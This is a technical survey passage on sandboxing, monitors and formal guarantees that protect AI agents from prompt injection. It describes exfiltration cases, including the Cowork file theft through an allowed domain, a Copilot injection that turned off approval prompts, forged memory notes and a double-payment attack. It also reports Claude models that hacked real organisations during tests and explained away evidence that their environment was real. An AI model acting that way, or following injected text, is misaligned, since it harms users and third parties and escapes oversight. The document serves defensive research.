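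In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked to only 89.6%. Neither would have stopped the remaining 110.

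The classifier did worse on dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and an early version of the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The same version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

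Later tests were more favourable. The security company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks had been optimised against an older model, and they succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the newer models even with all approval prompts and checks turned off. The test is therefore better evidence about the models than about the classifier. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wrote attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier initially missed 12% of these attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

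A classifier with a 7% miss rate is a good replacement for a person who misses most of what matters, but it is still only a guardrail. Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments describes it as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". For important changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review each action.

### Why only file and network limits would have stopped the theft

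In one exercise, an Anthropic employee unknowingly pasted a malicious prompt into Claude Code, which then sent out the employee's cloud credentials. Any kind of reviewer would have struggled to catch this, because programming agents normally read credentials files and send data over the web. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee who had just asked for the work.

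A file limit applies no matter who made the request. The theft fails at the first step if the credentials file is out of reach, and at the second if the outside address isn't on the network's allowlist. Either limit would have been enough here, but having both is safer because another prompt could ask for a different file or use a permitted address.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of Claude Code's documentation, explains that sandboxed commands can read the whole computer by default, except for certain forbidden folders. To protect a credentials file, a user has to explicitly forbid access to it. That rule covers shell commands but not Claude's file-reading tool, which needs a separate rule. It is simpler to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine that has never contained the credentials.

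The network limit also has an exception, because Claude Code normally asks the user for approval when a sandboxed command first needs a new domain. The deceived employee might well have agreed. The limit is reliable against attacks that arrive through the user only if administrators set Claude Code to refuse unlisted domains without asking.

After the exercise, the researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the researchers added a distinctive marker to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked it up.

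### Settings read before the user had granted trust

When a programmer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which involved code that could run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the project included a settings file that made Claude Code run a program at startup. Claude Code read this file before asking about trust, so a programmer who only wanted to look at a stranger's proposed change could run the stranger's code before answering the prompt.

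Anthropic fixed all three by having Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user accepts the folder. Sandboxing the agent's commands had not helped, because the program that was supposed to set up the sandbox was itself acting on untrusted input. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted to close this kind of gap by extending complete mediation to start-up. Anthropic now advises developers to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet.

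A trusted tool or file can also become unsafe later. A user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it after the user approves it. Files that persist between sessions, such as an agent's saved notes, pose a similar problem because an injection in one of them returns every time the agent starts. Anthropic expects to need checks on these files at the start of each session.

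### What an allowed domain permits

Cowork's virtual machine could contact only the domains on a list. The list had to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork can't work without it. In January 2026, Willison reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security firm PromptArmor had found a way to steal files through this permitted address.

The interface that runs the model also lets customers upload files to their accounts. PromptArmor showed that a malicious file in a shared folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Every component worked as its designers had intended. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations.

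Anthropic concluded that it had misunderstood its own list. It had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, when each entry was really a capability. If $L$ is the list of allowed domains and $F(d)$ is the set of functions that anyone can reach through domain $d$, then the list permits

$$\bigcup_{d \in L} F(d)$$

The person who writes a list of allowed domains is usually thinking of one use for each domain. A programmer may allow a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, but the same domain will accept uploads, comments and new public projects from anyone with an account. The approved Microsoft domain in EchoLeak was a similar case. What the list permits can also change without anyone editing it, because a domain's owner can add new functions at any time.

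A better rule must cover the request as well as the destination. Anthropic added a second proxy that decrypts Cowork's traffic to the interface and passes on only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's credential now fails. The proxy also removes the option to have Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because that is the only place where software can tell that a request comes from Cowork. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish it from any other customer's request. However, code that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy. The fix also covers only one domain. Every other domain on an allowlist needs its own rule about which functions and accounts are acceptable, similar to the GitHub proxy's check on branches.

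Anthropic's broader lesson is that its failures came from the proxy it had written itself. The hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's filters, which other companies had spent years defending against skilled attackers, all held.

### OpenAI's design for Codex

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a comparable design for Codex, its programming agent. A sandbox determines what a command can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for approval. On a programmer's computer, Codex uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, the same operating-system features as Claude Code. The main difference is that Codex starts with the sandbox on, the network closed and writing limited to the project, whereas a Claude Code user has to turn the sandbox on.

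Codex also keeps the folders holding its own settings and the project's version-control data read-only, even when it is allowed to write to everything else in the project. An injected instruction therefore can't change those folders to loosen the limits on the next session.

The cloud version of Codex divides each job into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and secrets such as passwords, because it may need to download software from private sources. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off network access before the agent starts. This is simpler than a proxy that adds credentials, and a hijacked agent has no secrets to misuse. However, it doesn't suit tasks that require the agent to use an authenticated service.

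OpenAI (2026) also described how its own staff use Codex. Administrators set requirements that employees can't override, including that Codex run in a sandbox. The agent can access known domains, is blocked from a few others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's stored copy, so the agent doesn't contact live sites. The stored pages can still contain injected text, but a search can't send data to an attacker's site. Certain commands that only look things up may run outside the sandbox without approval.

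Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses a model to handle many approvals. Codex's reviewer model checks only actions that the sandbox forbids or that would otherwise need a person's consent. If the reviewer crashes or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Its mistakes matter less than those of a classifier working without a sandbox, because the sandbox already confines most commands.

OpenAI acknowledges that filtering by domain has weaknesses. Codex checks which address a domain name points to before it connects, but an attacker who controls the domain's records may be able to change the address after the check. OpenAI recommends that anyone facing such an attacker also restrict traffic at a lower level of the network. Willison has complained that sandbox makers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how far to trust their products. He welcomed Anthropic's account as an exception, and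 OpenAI's documentation is similarly specific.

### A test that was not sealed off

In 2026, several Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended.

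Telling a model in a prompt that it has no internet access doesn't cut off that access. In these tests the false statement probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, without a reliable process for checking it. The company's new rules require testers to use a sandbox with no internet access by default, keep the keys to the model's interface outside it, and have someone verify the configuration before each evaluation. Prompts must now tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it can't. A model may still disobey that instruction, so software also monitors each run and ends it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

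## What can be proved about a boundary, and on which assumptions

Nobody can prove that a model will ignore an attacker's instructions, because nobody can predict how it will respond to every possible text. Researchers who want guarantees therefore assume that the attacker can choose, within stated limits, which text the model follows, and they prove a bound on what the agent can then do.

Researchers check these proofs with proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean, which accept a proof only if every logical step is valid. A proof assistant doesn't check whether the definitions match a real agent, so each theorem's usefulness depends on how realistic its assumptions are.

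### An agent that never obeys the attacker

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes another useful agent that non-interference would reject, an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting.

Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent. Both run under the same monitor and follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either agent reads any untrusted data. The reference agent's model also reads untrusted data, for example to find the amount on an invoice, but it never follows instructions in that data. The real agent is secure if an attacker can gain nothing from it that they couldn't also gain from the reference agent.

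For secrets, let $D(X)$ be the set of all pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending agent $X$ some content and watching its messages. The real agent is relatively secure if

$$D(\text{real}) \subseteq D(\text{reference})$$

An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar passes this test, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password-reset code, it fails, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

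### The payment that happens twice

The example of the invoice in Bob's latest email comes from a companion paper, in which Dongol applies the same comparison to actions. Let $TE(\tau)$ be the list of trusted inputs and effects in a run $\tau$, in order. Effects are actions such as payments and deletions. If the attacker's content changed this list, relative integrity requires a run $\hat\tau$ of the reference agent, with the same memory and trusted inputs, such that

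$$TE(\hat\tau) = TE(\tau)$$

The reference agent may read different attacker-supplied content from the agent being tested. An injection that changes the payee from Bob to Mallory passes, because an invoice naming Mallory would have the same effect. An injection that adds a second payment fails. An agent that always pays both Bob and Mallory, whatever the invoice contains, also passes, because no attacker controls that bug.

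AgentDojo has a banking task with this kind of attack. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well.

1. The plan reads the bill, makes one payment and never returns to the payment command. The reference agent therefore pays at most once, whatever the bill contains.
2. The real agent's model obeys the bill and proposes a payment to the attacker. The monitor allows it, because the agent may use the payment tool.
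3. The plan continues and pays the bill, which the monitor also allows.
4. The real agent has now paid twice, so relative integrity fails.

A monitor that checks one call at a time finds nothing wrong here. Relative security also holds, since the attacker learns nothing new from the extra payment.

Both of Dongol's fixes have drawbacks. The monitor can withdraw the payment tool as soon as the agent reads the bill, but then the agent can't pay the bill. Allowing payments only to the user's known billers lets the legitimate payment through, but an injection could still make the agent pay one of them twice.

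### Withdrawing tools after untrusted data arrives

Dongol's capability monitor keeps a set $C$ of tools that the agent may use, and allows a call only if its tool is in $C$. When the agent reads untrusted data, the monitor removes a fixed set $R$:

$$C \leftarrow C \setminus R$$

Dongol calls this a fence. If $R$ contains every tool that an injection could call, and nothing restores those tools, the agent has both relative security and relative integrity, whatever the plan and whichever texts the model obeys. The monitor silently refuses every injected call, so everything the attacker can observe comes from the plan, which the reference agent also follows.

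The boundary has to be in place before the agent first reads untrusted content. If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its mail tool, an injection in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is removed.

Dongol used Isabelle to test common defences on small model agents, and the table shows some of the results. The first row is a theorem about every plan, but many of the other successes cover only the attack in that model.

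| Defence | No new leaks | No new actions | Reason or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw tools at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | The plan loses those tools too |
| Withdraw tools after the agent has also read a secret | Fails | Fails | The injection acts first |
| Return the tools for the next request in the same conversation | Fails | Fails | The old email is still there |
| Markers around untrusted text | Fails | Fails | A worst-case model ignores them |
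| List of allowed web addresses | Holds | Fails | The agent may fetch an allowed page the plan never uses |
| Quarantined model without labels | Fails | Holds | Private notes can end up in an answer the plan sends anyway |
| Quarantined model with labels | Holds | Holds | The monitor also refuses the honest reply |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Fails | Fails | The injection uses the approval first |
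| User approves one exact call | Holds | Holds | Timing can still reveal something |

The last row assumes that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. Suppose an injection triggers a call to send a private value that happens to match the reply the user approved. The monitor allows the call, and the message leaves one step early. An attacker who can measure the delay learns that the private value matches the reply.

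Passing Dongol's tests doesn't make an agent useful. A monitor that refuses every call passes, because then neither agent does anything. Combining two secure agents can also produce an insecure one. An agent that can only read email is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent with both tools can leak the emails it reads by putting their contents in a web address.

Relative security is too lenient when the plan involves answering guesses. Suppose an agent's job is to tell people whether a code they submit is correct. For any two possible correct codes, some guess distinguishes them, so an injection that makes the agent reveal the whole code adds no new pair to $D$.

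Dongol found a real example in data from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to protect accounts with access codes. The same 18-character input got into 43 accounts, although their defences used 36 different codes. Dongol attached an invented private record to each account and replayed the recorded answers. Relative security and relative integrity both hold, because the reference would release any one of these records to someone who entered the right code, but no single input would obtain all 43 from the reference.

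A stricter property, relative robustness, catches this by requiring the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The simple fix is to compare codes in ordinary software instead of having the model compare them. Dongol selected the 43 accounts because they had this weakness, so they don't show how common it is.

The proofs do not cover many agents in use. An ordinary agent that chooses each call as it goes has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Dongol also excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as an attacker's search engine. A further exclusion is models that decide when to obey after seeing how the monitor responds, although real agents often see refusals and try something else.

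Isabelle checked every step of the proofs, so Claude Code's help in writing them is no reason to distrust them. But a person still had to confirm that the formal definitions matched those in the paper.

### A theorem about every program in a language

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of non-interference for every program in the LLMbda calculus, a programming language for agents. The language doesn't require a fixed plan, and the proof covers agents that write and run their own code. The one exception to non-interference is that secrets may affect whether a program finishes.

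A model's answers are partly random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ give the probability of each public result for two different secrets. Each may add up to less than one, because some runs never finish or a policy check stops them. The theorem guarantees that some $\omega$ satisfies

$$\mu \le \omega, \qquad \nu \le \omega, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

where $q$ ranges over the possible public results.

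Suppose an agent given one secret answers "yes" 50% of the time and "no" 40%, and fails to finish the other 10%. Given another secret, it answers "yes" 45% of the time and "no" 50%. The theorem permits this, because an $\omega$ of 50% for each answer covers both cases. It would not permit the second secret to give "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80%, because $\omega$ would have to be 50% for "yes" and 80% for "no", which adds up to 130%.

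The distance between the two sets of probabilities, defined as half the sum of the differences, can't exceed the average chance of not finishing. In the permitted example, the distance and the average chance are both 7.5%. If the agent always finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

Programs can also endorse untrusted data, as users can in Prudentia. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't cause secrets to leak, whatever the attacker writes. But neither theorem shows that the endorsed data was trustworthy.

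This gap matters in practice because the test agent could include endorsements in its plans. With the Qwen3.7-plus model, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs with endorsement and 30 without. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but the results suggest that some of the agent's usefulness comes from endorsement, which weakens its protection against untrusted data.

Lean checked both theorems, along with a third showing that the interpreter follows the language's definition. The interpreter is the program that runs the agent and calls the model, so there is no separate, unproved version. The third theorem assumes that each answer depends only on the conversation and chance, which would be false if the model service secretly used information from other conversations. The proof doesn't cover the code that sends requests over the network.

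### A limit on what the agent can ever do

*Trident* (2026) describes an agent that can change its plan in response to untrusted data. It adds a third model to the planner and the quarantined model. This third model writes policies from trusted inputs alone, as in Conseca.

In the main example, the user's manager, Jane, forwards an email from a caterer, and the user asks the agent to handle whatever the caterer requests in it. An administrator has already written a root policy that permits payments of up to $5,000 to three vendors on file. For this task, the policy-writing model narrows the permission to one payment. When the agent looks up the caterer, the monitor fills in the account number from the company's records.

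If an injection in the email supplies new bank details, the root policy blocks the payment. If the caterer requests a second, legitimate payment, the monitor prompts the user.

The first theorem guarantees that this structure holds throughout the task. Let $E_t$ be the calls that the agent's current policy allows at step $t$, and let $A_{\text{root}}$ be the calls that the root policy allows. Then

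$$E_t \subseteq A_{\text{root}}$$

Every call that runs must pass the full root policy, even if the user has approved it. An attacker's text can't add permissions, although it may persuade the user to approve something the root policy allows.

The second theorem limits how far untrusted data can steer the plan. As in FIDES, the planner can ask questions with a fixed set of answers, but here it never reads the untrusted data itself, and the monitor charges each question to a budget. Whether the email contains an invoice costs one bit, and which of the three vendors sent it costs $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. A second budget covers signals such as a refused call. If the budgets are $\beta$ and $\sigma$ bits, and the trusted inputs, user decisions and random choices stay the same, an attacker can cause at most

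$$2^{\beta + \sigma}$$

different sequences of proposals, replies and calls. With both budgets at zero, the attacker can't change the sequence at all. The count leaves out the contents of sealed values, so an attacker could still alter the text of an email that the agent sends.

This bound is very loose for realistic tasks. In tests on 45 tasks that mostly required the agent to plan around untrusted content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second, depending on the model. Just 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences, and an attacker needs only one harmful sequence that the policy permits. The budgets in these tests were also too large to stop anything. The protection came from the policies, user review and hiding untrusted text from the planner.

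No attack succeeded on those tasks when a simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. When software approved every request, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. These successes are consistent with the first theorem, because the root policy allowed the calls.

Lean checked both theorems for a mathematical model of the monitor. A separate tool, Nagini, verified selected parts of the actual Python code, including permission checks and budget accounting. *Trident* assumes that:

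- every tool call passes through the monitor
- each model sees only the text meant for it
- tools accurately declare what they read and change
- the root policy stays fixed
- the approval screen shows the user the exact call

It doesn't guarantee confidentiality. If the agent accepts a meeting invitation, for example, the sender learns that the user is free at that time.

### Permissions that run out

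In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) prove properties of a monitor that enforces permissions that the agent can use up. In their main example, the agent's task is to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The agent creates a public version with a tool called Sanitize, looks up Alice's address in a company directory and sends the email. The monitor tracks which tool produced each value and how many times the agent has used each permission.

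For this task, they prove that any email the monitor allows has all of these properties:

- Sanitize produced its text.
- It goes to the address from the designated directory lookup.
- A reviewer has approved that exact message.
- It is the only one the agent may send during the task.

A failed attempt also uses up the permission, so the agent can't send a duplicate when it is unclear whether the first email went out.

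Policy changes can be surprisingly risky when permissions have a limited number of uses, because widening one permission can block an action that was previously allowed. Suppose an agent has one permission to delete file B once, followed by another to delete file A once, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

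Shivakumar and colleagues therefore built a checker to certify changes that keep every previously permitted workflow working. In a test on 51 changes they wrote themselves, it certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change isn't necessarily safe. For example, raising the email limit from one to two keeps every old workflow but also allows a second email if a reviewer approves it.

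The core of the monitor runs as Lean code, and Lean checked proofs about important parts of it, such as how it tracks where values came from. Python code outside the proofs translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools. The theorems apply only if this code runs the same call that the core checked and the monitor handles one call at a time.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

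Although the systems differ, their guarantees depend on similar assumptions. Each can fail while the monitor works as designed.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| No action avoids the monitor | Showing the user an answer makes the application load an image from an outside server |
| Tools do what their descriptions state | A tool deletes more files than it declares |
| Labels are right | The agent treats a calendar as trusted, although outsiders can add invitations |
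| The policy matches what people want | A root policy lets any task open any web page, including the attacker's |

The last failure occurred in *Trident*'s tests, in one of 909 attacked AgentDojo runs with the model gpt-oss-120b. The injection was an instruction to visit a web page, and the root policy for Slack tasks allowed the agent to do this without approval.

The monitor also needs protection from the agent's permitted actions. A 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot let an instruction in a source file make the agent turn off all approval prompts by changing a project setting. The agent could then run a command that would normally need approval. Dongol shows that relative integrity fails in this case and holds again once the agent can no longer change the settings.

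Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a compromised directory can defeat a correct monitor. In the task with Alice's report, this could happen as follows:

1. An attacker replaces Alice's address in the company directory.
2. The agent makes the designated lookup and receives the attacker's address.
3. The monitor stores that address as the only permitted recipient, as its rule requires.
4. The agent proposes to send the public version of the report there. The text came from Sanitize, the address matches the stored one, and the agent hasn't sent anything yet.
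5. If a reviewer who doesn't know Alice's address approves the message, the monitor allows it.

The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the email goes to the address from the directory. If the agent proposed Alice's real address, the monitor would reject it. If a second lookup returned a different address, the monitor would block all further sending, but that helps only if the lookup happens before the email goes out.

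A policy can also omit something that its author took for granted. Shivakumar and colleagues' original policy required the text sent to Alice to be public, but not to come from Sanitize. When they replayed calls from earlier agent runs, the monitor allowed five emails that contained other public text. They added a rule requiring the text to come from Sanitize, and the monitor then refused all five. But the agent could still run Sanitize on text from an attacker and send Alice the result, so they needed another rule requiring Sanitize's input to come from the report.

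## What still gets through, and what the boundary costs in usefulness

A monitor can work as designed and still let an attacker do harm, because some harms require only permitted actions. Better rules can prevent some of these harms, but a monitor that checks actions can't detect false statements. Stricter rules also block more of the user's own work, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss to accept.

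### Harm through permitted actions

A permitted action can have harmful content, such as the false pressure report that got past the strongest monitor built by Aljumaily and colleagues. They also describe an email to a permitted recipient that contains a phishing link. Software can catch the link. *Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a system that can restrict links in outgoing messages to those from the user's request or an approved tool. No comparable rule recognises a false sentence, so catching one takes independent data to check it against or a person who knows the facts.

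An attacker may also want only to give the user a misleading answer. One attacker goal in AgentDojo's travel suite is to get a particular sentence into the agent's reply. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) leaves the 20 test cases with this goal out of its attack counts because its defence controls only tool calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems fail on much the same cases. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring, which searches for a text string, counted the quotation as a successful attack. The paper treats such cases as a limit of information-flow control in general. Only the model's own resistance and the user's judgement protect against a misleading answer.

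Permitted steps can also do harm in combination. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a user who asks a group of agents to give Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. One of the sites contains an instruction to send someone else a malicious link. The agents may read websites, pass requests to each other and post on Slack, and those steps are enough to carry the instruction into the Slack agent's plan. This is boundary laundering, which multi-CaMeL prevents. When a single agent repeats a permitted step, such as a payment, only a rule about the whole plan or a permission that runs out can limit the repetition. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's own policies can't do this because they check one call at a time.

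Other harms come from gaps in the policy. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares an agent's calls with those planned by a separate planner that never reads outside text. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the plan includes a payment, but the planner has no independent source for the amount or the account. An attacker who can alter the bill can therefore redirect the money. A register of approved vendors would close this gap for a company's regular suppliers, but someone has to check the details for a new one.

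### Injected text that returns from memory

Many agents save notes, project instructions or records of unfinished work and read them in later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or malicious text into this saved material. The agent may act on it weeks later, in a conversation that contains nothing suspicious. Anthropic expects the problem to grow because agents are keeping more material between sessions.

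*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) studies agents that must complete a safety step before they continue. The attacker plants a note, written as if by the agent, claiming that the step is already done. A detector called SENTINEL looks for suspicious phrases and numbers in these notes. The researchers gave an attacking model SENTINEL's list of warning signs and told it after each attempt whether SENTINEL had caught the note or the agent had rejected it. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the forged notes then worked in at least 294 of 300 trials, whether or not SENTINEL was running.

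The proposed defence checks a record of what the agent ran, regardless of how the note is worded. No forged note succeeded in 300 trials with either GPT model, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.3%. The defence works because software can look up whether a step ran. It wouldn't help against a note saying that a supplier has changed banks, since software can't confirm or refute that from the agent's records. Labels stored with the note would at least mark it as untrusted.

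File and network limits still apply when an agent's memory is completely compromised, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out.

Attackers can also exploit defences that learn from experience. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) examines SED, a defence that writes new rules after attacks. A single successful injection could make SED learn a rule so much broader than the attack that it blocked legitimate actions. SED still stopped the attacks it had stopped before, so a test that counted only successful attacks would have missed the damage. SED sometimes learned overly broad rules even without an attacker.

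Memory defences also have drawbacks in harmless conversations. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four of them in such conversations: cleaning the text, checking its source, having a language model look for anomalies, and reordering the memories an agent retrieves. In every conversation, using several together gave the same accuracy as the anomaly detector alone, but the two stages that used a language model each added to the number of tokens used. The paper also warns that accuracy doesn't measure how often a defence withholds a memory from the agent.

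### Adaptive attacks on defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues broke twelve guardrails but did not include systems that set the plan in advance. Aljumaily and colleagues cite one attempt to fill this gap, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In it, researchers at the security company LaunchSafe attacked Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and as the model that writes and updates Progent's policy. Their adaptive attack presented the attacker's action as an approved part of the task to try to get the policy-writing model to permit it.

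| Average over three AgentDojo suites | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, fixed attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one. The researchers suspect that its gentler wording, chosen to deceive the policy writer, was less persuasive to the agent. They tried only one handwritten attack on a weak model, and the agent ignored every injection in the office suite even without a defence. LaunchSafe is also building a product on this kind of defence. The test therefore gives Progent a little support, but it was much less demanding than the search that broke the guardrails. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) still describes Progent's policy updates as vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

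Cardei and colleagues ran a stronger test on CoDA. Their agents use diffusion language models, which draft a whole output and refine it over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In each round, CoDA's code rules out tool names and argument values that the policy forbids. For instance, if the only permitted recipient is Alice, the model can't complete a call that names anyone else. CoDA enforces the policy while the model generates the call, rather than through a separate monitor afterwards, but it too follows fixed rules that the attacker's text can't change.

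The attacker used the search method of Nasr and colleagues, with up to 100 queries per scenario, and could see the agent's behaviour but not the policy. When people had checked and revised the policies, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four suites, with either of two diffusion models. When a language model wrote the policies without human review, attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and none in the other three suites. The enforcement code was the same both times, so the banking failures came from the policies.

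Another approach is to assume that the attacker already controls the model. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) protects browser agents with labels on individual parts of a web page. A shop, for example, would mark its own prices as trusted and its customers' reviews as untrusted. In the paper's tests, whenever untrusted content reached a model, the attacker could choose that model's output, which is at least as much control as any wording of an attack could give.

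None of the 56 attacks succeeded against SPIDES with any of five recent models. Two other defences for browser agents did worse, although both also use rules outside the main model:

- **SOPGuard** asks for approval when data moves from one website to another. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded, because an attacker can also do harm within one site, for example by having the agent post private account details in a public comment.
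- **UCM** hides text written by other users but lets a quarantined model return a number or a choice from a list. Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded, because the attacker could choose the returned value.

A boundary outside the model can therefore prevent a harm only if its rules cover it. SPIDES's labels list websites as permitted readers, so they can't always distinguish between two people on the same site. SPIDES also needs website operators to label their pages, which they have little reason to do until many agents use the labels.

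The least favourable result comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which adapted Progent and the core idea of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands. Across five models, nine of ten comparisons showed no clear reduction in successful attacks. The CaMeL version kept only a check on commands, because adapting the full system to a shell was too large a job for the study. The paper's conclusion covers only these adaptations. The result is consistent with the general difficulty of judging a shell command from its text, and it suggests that developers who copy only part of a design may not get all of its protection.

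*The LLMbda Calculus* found a different weakness when it ran CaMeL with its policies off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program that could call any tool the file requested. The attacker could then choose the actions without changing the plan, so a fixed plan protects the user only if it narrowly limits which actions the agent can take. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

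In these studies, attackers succeeded because of narrow rules, faulty policies or incomplete implementations. None got a forbidden action past a monitor that checked it against a correct policy. That is encouraging, but the tests are few, and the defences' own designers ran most of them.

### Five designs on fifteen small models

Many defences rely on the agent's own model to write the program or policy that software then enforces. Xu and colleagues tested whether small models can do this. They ran CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT on 15 open-weights models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. IPIGuard has the model plan a network of tool calls in advance, and DRIFT has it plan a sequence of calls and a list of constraints.

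Their own system, CapLite, relies less on the model. The model plans every call that changes something before it reads any tool results. Ordinary code then allows such a call only if its recipient, amount or other important target appears in the user's request or the user confirms it. Injected text can't add a payment or redirect one, but it can still affect dates, the text of a message and the final answer.

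The table gives averages over the 15 models on AgentDojo. An episode is one run of a task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
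| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0.00% | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

The safer designs mostly completed fewer tasks, which was part of why they were safer. An attack that needs the agent to send an email fails if the agent never manages to send one. No attacks succeeded against DRIFT on four models, but it completed less than 10% of the attacked tasks on each. With one model, Granite 4.2 8B, CaMeL had no runnable program in 68% of episodes. These broken agents would rank among the most secure if judged only by attack success.

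CapLite's protection comes partly from its check on recipients, amounts and other targets, not only from inaction. When Xu and colleagues removed the check, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded across eight models. The agents' task completion rate without attacks also rose by 5.6 percentage points, so the check had been blocking some useful work. Two attacks written specifically against CapLite failed in all 272 attempts.

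A mistake in a model-written policy could let an attack through, whereas a mistake in a model-written CaMeL program usually left the agent doing nothing. Larger models didn't reliably write better policies. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success against Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest, because larger models also followed injections more often. CaMeL programs did improve with model size in the Gemma 4 family, where the share of episodes without a runnable program fell from 22.9% to 3.3%.

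These results are most relevant to agents that run on a laptop or phone. The four older designs came from researchers who worked mainly with large models, and Xu and colleagues turned off the small models' extended reasoning. The ranking could change with a frontier model.

### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

AgentDojo may overstate the usefulness of designs that plan ahead. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, the planner can tell from the request that it should read the file and then send money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring a new plan along the way. A design that failed all six would lose about 6 percentage points, which is easy to overlook in an average. The count depends on the definition, though. The FIDES team counts 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as having actions that depend on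 untrusted data.

AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can make the agent ignore every instruction in outside text with little loss of usefulness. On the real web, a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and an agent that ignores it can't buy anything.

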